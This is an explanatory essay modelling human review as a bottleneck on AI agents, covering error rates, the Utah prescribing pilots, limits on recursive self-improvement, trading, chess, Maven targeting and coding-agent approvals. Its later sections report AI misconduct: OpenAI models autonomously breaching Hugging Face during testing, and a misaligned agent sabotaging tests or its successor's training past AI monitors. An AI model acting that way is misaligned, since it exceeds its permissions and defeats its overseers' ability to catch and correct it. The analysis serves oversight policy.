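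| Items per day | Minutes per item | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors missed | Items that go out faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 48 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 96 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.0% |
| 240 | 2 | 12 | 2.2 | 9.8 | 4.1% |
| 2,400 | 0.2 | 120 | 2.4 | 117.6 | 4.9% |

The reviewer can never catch more than 2.4 errors a day. A review is most productive at the very start, when it catches errors at a rate of 10% a minute. Even at that rate all day, the reviewer would find only 480 × 10% × 5% = 2.4 errors, but the number of missed errors keeps growing with the number of items.

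Quick reviews catch more errors per day than slow ones. But a two-minute review lowers the share of faulty items only from 5% to 4.1%, which is only slightly better than no review.

Whether this matters depends on what a missed error costs. Suppose a sound item earns one unit, a caught error earns nothing and a missed error costs L units. If L is 5, reviewing 240 items a day is worth about eight times as much as reviewing 24. The two rates are worth the same when L is about 21. If L is 100, the best rate is 16 items a day, at half an hour each, and reviewing 240 would cause the firm a large loss.

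### Over-reliance on automation

The model assumes that every minute of review is equally good. Research on automation, much of it older than today's AI, gives reasons to doubt this. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

Qi and Wang summarise later findings. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and process control, found that even trained experts relied too much on automated aids, overlooking problems and following bad advice. Standard remedies did not eliminate the problem. In a 2023 study, wrong AI outputs led radiologists to misdiagnose cases they would otherwise have got right.

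In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make the problem worse. Their paper reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can read them, and ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. Users then take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they need to judge it.

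In the review-time model, errors would then take longer to find. If the 10 in the formula rose to 20, a 20-minute review would catch 63% of errors instead of 86%. The reviewer would miss 2.7 times as many, but a firm that recorded only review times would see no change.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how users' fatigue could make later agents harder to check. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents may then produce more of them.

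There is less evidence that long use of agents wears reviewers down than there is of over-reliance in general. It includes developers' accounts of their own experience and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, neither of which measures how many of an agent's errors reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and because agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But some users do seem to adapt, since Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent interrupted it more often than new users did.

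People can also prevent errors before the final review. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while agents worked, but they revised plans with the agents beforehand and suggested solutions. If this reduces errors, a shorter review at the end may be enough.

### When people misjudge the AI

Even an attentive reviewer has to decide how long to spend on each item, and can get this wrong by misjudging the AI. Qi and Wang model this choice mathematically. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends t minutes reviewing and correcting the result. The worker wants to complete as many successful projects as possible, so they must weigh a longer review of one project against starting another.

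The next table applies their model to a 480-minute day. Setup takes ten minutes, and a review of t minutes repairs a failed project with probability 1 − e^(−t/10).

| AI's true success rate | Success rate the worker expects | Review per project | Projects per day | Successful projects per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 11.5 minutes (the worker's own attempt) | 22.4 | 15.3 |
| 18% | 18% | 8.5 minutes | 26.0 | 16.9 |
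| 26% | 26% | 6.9 minutes | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| 18% | 37% | 4.2 minutes | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| 26% | 50% | none | 48.0 | 12.4 |

Workers who judge the AI correctly gain from a better model, and those who underrate it also gain, but more slowly than they could. A worker who overrates the AI by enough completes fewer successful projects with the better model than with the worse one, and fewer than with no AI at all. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox.

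Experience may not correct people's mistaken beliefs about how reliable an AI is. They often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice, and a new model may arrive before they have learned much about the old one.

The paradox follows from the model's assumptions, and Qi and Wang did not test it on people. They may understate the danger, because a failed project in their model earns nothing but does no further harm. If an unreviewed failure could delete a customer's data, skipping the review would be worse than the table shows.

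### An experiment in which better models did not improve the result

People can also spoil good AI work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly gave each person one of 13 AI models or none. They did tasks typical of their professions, which took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled a participant's pay.

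The quality comparison covers only tasks that needed no outside tools, such as analysis and report writing. People's grades averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. But people who used AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved on the weaker models' work and made the strongest models' work worse.

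On these tasks, each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 11%. The quality of the finished work did not measurably fall, but it did not improve as the models did.

The experiment did not test review directly. Participants worked with a chatbot and could use as much or as little of its output as they liked, so some of the strong models' best work may not have reached the final version. The pay also gave them no reason to aim higher than a five. If Merali divided people evenly, each of the 14 groups had about 36 people, and the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

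An earlier experiment, on translation, had a different result. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), which has the same main title as the later paper, reports on 300 professional translators who completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. So people don't always cancel out the gains from better models.

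For work like the reports in the 2025 experiment, a firm with a strong model might get better results if people changed less of what the model wrote. But an average grade is a poor measure of rare, serious errors, which are often the reason a person checks the work.

### When a shorter review raises the ceiling

In the review-time model, the share of items that go out faulty is

q × e^(−t/τ)

where q is the share that arrive faulty and τ (tau) is the time constant, which has been ten minutes so far. A lower τ means that the reviewer finds errors faster. With q at 5%, a 20-minute review lets through 0.7%. A two-minute review can match that if better agents bring q down to 0.8%, or if better tools bring τ down to one minute. One person can then direct ten times as much work at the same standard, and the ceiling has risen. If q and τ stay where they were, the firm has merely removed most of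 the check.

Even at the same standard, ten times as many items means ten times as many errors getting through. To keep the number of missed errors constant, the firm would have to cut q to 0.08%. This stricter target makes sense when each error does serious harm, such as exposing a patient's records.

A lower q may also raise τ, because people who rarely find an error may stop looking carefully. If q is 0.8%, someone who reviews 240 items a day would see only about two faulty ones. Qi and Wang cite research by Bastani and Cachon showing that more reliable AI can make it harder for firms to motivate people to stay vigilant.

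A firm can catch more errors in the same review time by focusing on the riskiest items. Suppose 24 of the day's 240 items contain half of the 12 errors. If the reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of these and skips the rest, they catch 5.2 errors, compared with 2.2 when every item gets equal time. The limit of 2.4 no longer applies because it assumed that errors were spread evenly. But the firm has to know which items are risky. If it chose the 24 at random, the reviewer would catch only one error. This method beats equal reviews only if the 24 chosen items contain at least 21% of the errors.

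AI pre-checks can remove errors before a person sees the work. A pre-check that catches five-sixths of the 12 errors leaves two. Two-minute reviews then let through the same 0.7% as 20-minute reviews did without the pre-check. Almost all of the improvement comes from the pre-check. The person reviews for eight hours a day and catches about one error every three days, and may catch fewer if the remaining errors are the hardest to see. Like a second digest, the pre-check should come from a different model than the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement, to supplement human review.

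A firm can test whether a quick review works by planting known errors. If a reviewer finds four out of 20, the review catches about 20% of such errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the catch rate for real errors could be lower. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, though they acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

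### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne in a one-year Utah pilot that reduces human review in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and that the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. The table assumes that one physician takes five minutes per review and that the final sample covers 10% of prescriptions.

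| Stage | What the physician checks | Does the patient wait for the check? | Physician time per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes out | Yes | 83 hours |
| Up to the 500th patient | Every prescription, afterwards | No | 83 hours |
| Later patients | A regular sample, afterwards | No | 8 hours, plus problem cases |

The second stage removes waiting time without reducing the time a physician spends on each prescription. Patients get their prescriptions sooner, but the number a physician can handle per day rises only in the third stage.

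Accounts of the pilot differ on the number of physicians and the sampling schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a single physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians approve each of the first prescriptions and that the later sample is 10% each month. In that account, physicians also review every case involving an escalation or a side effect. Having two physicians approve each prescription would double the time in the first row.

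According to ABC News, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. It therefore has to gather evidence before it reduces review, a step that a firm under pressure to work faster might skip. But 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500. Physicians may also agree more readily if they see the AI's choice first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's, which would make the agreement figure more informative.

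They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work. In Utah, the company's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, though it also provides for state-vetted outside auditors.

Utah had already tried a similar schedule with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then random samples of about 10%. Restarting for each class is sensible because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. Review in the pilot also depends on risk. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that the AI must pass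 cases with conflicting information to a physician.

Utah's medical licensing board wanted Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot shut down (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot*). In the first five months, the AI generally agreed with physicians (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*), but the sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reviewing.

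Reviewing prescriptions afterwards suits acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using the wrong one without lasting harm, but it would be a poor check on a drug whose first dose could be fatal.

A random sample doesn't have to grow with the number of patients, so checking it would take no more of the physicians' time as the firm grew. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, whether it comes from 1,000 prescriptions or 100,000. But at 100,000 prescriptions, about 2,000 would be wrong, and the sample would include about two of them.

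The problem cases would still take more of physicians' time as the number of patients grew. If 1% of 100,000 prescriptions led to a side effect or an escalation, and each of these cases took a physician 15 minutes, the total would be 250 hours.

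## The ceiling as a safety brake

In the first stage of the Utah pilot, the AI can't prescribe faster than physicians approve its prescriptions. This limits the company's output, but it also limits how many patients a faulty system can reach before a physician can stop it. Some people value the human limit on AI work for the same reason. They worry most about AI research, because better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI.

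### What a slow human part protects against

In the running example, the agents do nine hours of machine work and then wait for a review. If they misunderstand the goal or start doing something harmful, they can do at most nine hours of such work before a person sees the results. Making the machines 100 times faster doesn't change this limit, because the agents finish the same work in about five minutes and then wait. Without reviews, the faster agents could do 800 hours' worth of mistaken or harmful work in an eight-hour day.

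Reviewers miss problems, but a long project gives them many chances to catch one. If each review has a 20% chance of exposing a problem, independently of the others, ten reviews have an 89% chance of exposing it at least once.

The argument is stronger for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this process, and that if left unchecked it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

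An invented example shows how much human time can matter. Suppose one generation of models takes nine months of machine work and one month of human direction, and each generation halves the machine time the next one needs.

| Human part of each generation | Months for 5 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Always one month | 22.4 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
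| One month at first, then halves each time | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Halves each time, but a rule adds a two-month wait | 29.4 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

Without people, the total never exceeds 18 months, however many generations there are. If every generation needs a month of human direction, new ones can't arrive more than once a month, so people have some time to notice what has changed.

Liang expects some protection because discoveries depend on one another. A misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what people want, could not develop many new capabilities at once, so "there would be warning signs". But the discoveries need not come from people, and Liang also points out that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a researcher could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. People would then have only those few days to notice the signs and act.

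### Brakes by accident and brakes by rule

In the running example, the hour that people take is an incidental brake. It slows the work only because they need that long. An imposed brake is a rule that makes the work wait or stop even when people could let it continue.

Whenever firms save human time, they weaken an incidental brake on AI work. If a firm hands over 90-hour tasks instead of nine-hour ones, its agents can do ten times as much work before anyone checks it. In the table, once the month of human time halves with each generation, 20 generations take only 20 months.

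There are signs that this is happening. Anthropic reports that its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development.

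People who want to keep a brake ask for rules because an imposed brake need not weaken as models improve. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed that summer. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

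### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic has adopted two brakes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement of one of them. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

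The other brake is a waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving the capabilities of future models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling such waits "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and allow an agency to lengthen it.

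The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The postponement is short because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep finding better training methods in November and December and use them in the run that starts in January.

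Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can also be true, because a company may lose customers by releasing a model late even if dangerous capabilities are barely delayed.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect if companies keep it up, because it applies to every new frontier model. But research continues with the previous model during each wait. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the wait delays research by only 1.3 days. If it would double the speed, the delay is seven days. The wait therefore slows research most when models are improving fastest, which is when a brake is most useful. The delays also add up, because each one pushes back the research that later models build on.

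Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a different brake in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power. The table compares the estimates.

| Brake | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
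| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", a runaway phase of self-improvement | About a year |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent evidence for one another. The estimates for waits are medians of wide ranges or results from a single model, and they assume that companies keep waiting throughout the period of rapid progress.

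The mathematician Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If people would lose control after six more generations of Claude, and research stops completely during each wait, waiting 14 days per generation delays that loss by 84 days. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. Gould and Bostock get 37 days, less than half as much, largely because they don't assume that research stops.

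In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow research immediately and a deployment lag to have more effect in the long term. They would combine the two if politics allowed.

### A code, a bill and an EU law

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would require models themselves to put human control above finishing a task, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that needs a customer database it has no permission to open would have to leave the task unfinished, even if it found a colleague's password in a file. This protects decision points that agents could otherwise get past, but it also means more waiting for people. According to THE Journal, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

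Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban recursive self-improvement by law. Reason reports that in November 2026 he called for a "skinny bill" on this in the next Congress. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to a broader bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That bill bans systems with any of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

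Reason opposes the bill and argues that it would outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors said that today's models can automate research. A narrower ban would face a similar difficulty. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, so the ban would have to specify how much of the work AI may lead or what people must still do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data, which worries few people. At the other, a model could build its successor without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period restricts when a company may use a new model for research of any kind, so no one has to define how much help is too much. Someone still has to decide which models are capable enough for the rule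 to apply.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on such systems.

For most systems, this requires monitoring in Drexler's sense, so the work can continue while people watch. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The police can then act on no more matches than the reviewers can check, however quickly the system finds them.

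Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act generally does not cover research on AI systems before they reach the market, so Article 14 would do little to slow AI research that speeds up further AI research.

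### Whether the brake would hold

A voluntary brake binds only the companies that adopt it, and they can later weaken or drop it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, then softened that commitment in February. Anthropic also adopted 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommended, which BNN Bloomberg attributes partly to pressure from investors and competitors.

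A brake adopted by only one company may not delay the danger by much, even if that company sticks to it. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and its rival in 26. If only the leader slows down, by four months, the rival still reaches the capability in month 26, so the delay is two months. A national law could bind both companies but not their foreign competitors. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has more room to slow down than its lead of a few months suggests, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

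The time gained also has to be put to good use. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the risks of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies use it to work on alignment.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Gan models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to early safety research lowers it to 51% without delaying any capability. Gan's best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. Almost all the benefit in these cases comes from safety research. But the 75% is an assumption, and because the model limits how long any capability can be delayed,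 its results don't cover a pause of many years.

Anthropic's wait, as Amodei describes it, restricts what the company does with a new model for 14 days but doesn't specify any tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring safety tests during the wait. A company would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and then use that model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The period might have to grow because some problems appear only when agents work for a long time or in large groups. For example, a 14-day test would miss misbehavior that starts after agents have worked together for three weeks.

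Testers already have too little time. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A mandatory wait would help them only if they had access to the model from the start and didn't rush their reviews.

Companies may also brake too late. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises plans to halt development only when a company can't show that its next model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Better training methods could also leak to other companies before anyone builds a dangerous model.

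A brake on research protects least against harm that needs no new research. Liang expects AI to need little human input to carry out known cyberattacks, make weapons from known biology or use known methods of manipulation, because models have already learned so much about them. A research project of 20 work cycles gives people 20 chances to notice a problem, but an attack may take only one cycle. In the running example, an attack that takes six hours of machine work would be over before the first review. A review also won't stop an attack that the person directing the AI wants.

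Agents can also cause this kind of harm without anyone asking them to. Axios reports that OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A waiting period would not have prevented this, because companies are supposed to test their models during that period. Secure test environments and approval before risky actions would offer more protection, as would a rule like Microsoft's if the models reliably followed it.

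## The ceiling as a reason to remove people

The hour of human work that protects a firm from its machines' mistakes also reduces its output, and the loss grows as the machines get faster. Some people had proposed keeping advanced AI safe by letting it only give advice. Such a "tool AI" would work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that firms would come to prefer "agent AIs", which act by themselves, because a person who has to approve every action is usually the slowest step.

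Branwen gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. By Amdahl's law, better software can never make the program more than twice as fast, and rivals without an overseer don't have this limit. Branwen also writes that removing a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by no more than 10%. The correct figure is 11%, because the work then takes 90% of the time and 1/0.9 is 1.11.

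Branwen adds that agents would be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run, whereas a system that only advises has to learn from whatever people give it.

### What a firm gains by removing the person

With a person, a work cycle takes h + m/k hours. Without one it takes m/k, so removing the person speeds up the cycle by

(h + m/k) / (m/k) = 1 + hk/m

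Unlike the speed-up in Amdahl's law, the gain from removing people has no ceiling and grows in proportion to the speed of the machines. If errors in unreviewed work destroy part of its value, a firm that counts only output still comes out ahead as long as the share of value lost is smaller than the share of the present cycle time that people take up.

| Machine speed-up (k) | Cycle with the person | Cycle without | Gain from removing the person | Loss per cycle that would cancel the gain |
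|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.11 times | 10% |
| 10 | 1.9 hours | 54 minutes | 2.1 times | 53% |
| 100 | 1.09 hours | 5.4 minutes | 12 times | 92% |

A review is worth keeping at the machines' starting speed if it saves more than a tenth of the work's value. But if the machines were 100 times faster, the firm could skip the review, throw away nine-tenths of the work, and still produce more than it would with review.

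The incentive to remove people is stronger when one person directs many agents. At ten times the starting speed, ten agents and one person finish at most one cycle an hour. Without the person, the agents finish 11 cycles an hour, if there is demand for that much work.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats errors as a steady loss, but some errors are rare and very expensive. Suppose each cycle is worth $1,000 and the machines run at ten times their starting speed. Without the person, one cycle in 10,000 causes an accident that costs $10 million. Accidents then cost an average of $1,000 a cycle, which cancels everything the work earns. But a firm that tries this for 1,000 cycles, or about five weeks, has a 90% chance of having no accident. Its income would double, and it might conclude that the review had wasted time.

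The firm may not have to pay for all the damage from an accident either. If nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people and no court makes the firm liable, accidents cost it only $100 a cycle. It then earns about $1,000 an hour without the person, compared with $526 with one, even though removing the person makes society worse off.

Errors can also carry over from one cycle to the next. If each of 20 dependent cycles has a 5% chance of an unnoticed error that ruins the project, only 36% of projects succeed. Removing the person would then cut the number of successful projects by about a quarter at ten times the starting speed, but would still raise it more than fourfold at 100 times.

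### Trading

High-speed trading firms took people out of individual trades long ago. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) summarises a study of 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The average race to exploit an outdated price lasted 79 microseconds. About 2,500 such races could run back to back in the fifth of a second that a person might need to react. The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for a fifth of trading volume, and the study estimated their worldwide value at about $5 billion a year.

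Branwen cites Knight Capital as an example of the danger. On 1 August 2012, the American broker's automated system was supposed to fill 212 customer orders but sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Branwen finds this unsurprising, since no firm of this kind could stay profitable with many people in its loops.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms and could not stop the orders. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading by removing new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers send faulty orders too.

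Having a person approve every order would have prevented Knight's loss but also ended its business. Amdahl's law explains why Knight had nobody in that role, but not why it skipped checks that wouldn't have slowed trading. In a rollout that began five days before the loss, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. Before the market opened on the day of the loss, the system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

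### Chess

In chess, keeping a person in the loop at first improved play and later began to cause losses. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three computers won a 2005 online tournament against teams that included strong grandmasters. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), teams of people and machines outperformed both the best people and the best machines in a series of such tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Branwen puts the turning point at around 2007, when teams increasingly lost because a person had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

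The trend went furthest in correspondence chess, which allows players to use computers. In the 2016 world final, 87% of the games were draws, according to The Washington Times (2016). Jon Edwards, a later champion, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that strong events now regularly end without a single win. One of his own wins in the world final came from a clerical error.

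Correspondence chess players have days to consider a move, so slowness can't be the reason they add so little to their engines' play. Better machines therefore strengthen the incentive to remove people, because waiting for a person holds up more work and the person's review adds less.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, describe a person who overrules a much stronger engine as an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve a move and many to spoil it. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. In chess, however, people remained useful for choosing and tuning the programs. Everyone also agrees on what counts as winning at chess, which is rarely true of a firm's projects.

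### Military targeting

The United States used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before. That is about one target every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs two hours to check a target properly, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours. Unless commanders find ten times as many analysts, each target gets a tenth of the attention.

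One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that a US investigation had found the United States responsible. Accounts of Maven's part in this differ:

- Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites sources who told CNN that the military had based the coordinates on outdated intelligence. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target.
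- In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), one expert could not say whether AI was at fault, and another thought that a failure to update the intelligence would be a human error.
- A newsletter by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg report on an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the newsletter's title, over-reliance on AI was only one of several causes in that report, along with old satellite imagery and staff cuts.
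- The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials told Newsweek the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If so, the military kept people in the process but sped it up beyond what they could check. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* describes experts' worry that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp.

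Faster targeting might be defensible if it made strikes more accurate, but Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

### Approvals in coding agents and AI companies

People who use coding agents face a milder version of the same choice whenever the agent asks for permission. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and stops ten times to ask, waiting a minute each time. Turning the requests off would double its speed. Users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of requests, so at a minute per request, the agent waits about 33 minutes for each action a person refuses. That is a long time to wait if the refusal only prevents a clumsy edit, but very little if it prevents the deletion of a customer database.

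Some of those approvals are probably careless, given the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. When they are, the requests still take time but catch few problems, which makes the case for removing them look stronger than it should.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how people usually go from approving each action to monitoring a stream of actions, and then to reading a summary afterwards. It argues that firms will treat human approval as a bottleneck and remove it when software can repair a security flaw in seconds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that laboratories let AI choose routine experiments and require human approval only for hazardous or irreversible ones. In the database example, this would keep the one approval request that matters and drop the rest.

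AI companies have already handed over most of the review of their own agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) explains this by Amdahl's law and points to the long waits for people in Anthropic's Claude sessions. Automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

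People could never have reviewed every transcript. The figures imply at least 50 million transcripts a week, and reading each for one minute would take over 20,000 full-time staff. But the arrangement relies on AI monitors to choose what people see. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could sabotage the tests or influence the training of its successor, and that each generation could pass the misalignment on to a more capable one.

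### Drexler's reply

In section 27 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler accepts that competition will push people out of some decisions, but not the most important ones. He says AI systems will take over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or placing a trade, because these often have to be fast. Strategic decisions guide action over months or years, so their quality matters more than their speed.

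Here too, Drexler proposes that people choose among options suggested by AI systems, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Even under pressure, a leader could scan a short list and pick one by instinct. A strategy can also include fast responses that people approved in advance, as American nuclear plans do. Leaders who gave up the authority to decide would take on growing risks for shrinking benefits, so Drexler expects them to keep it unless someone forces them out.

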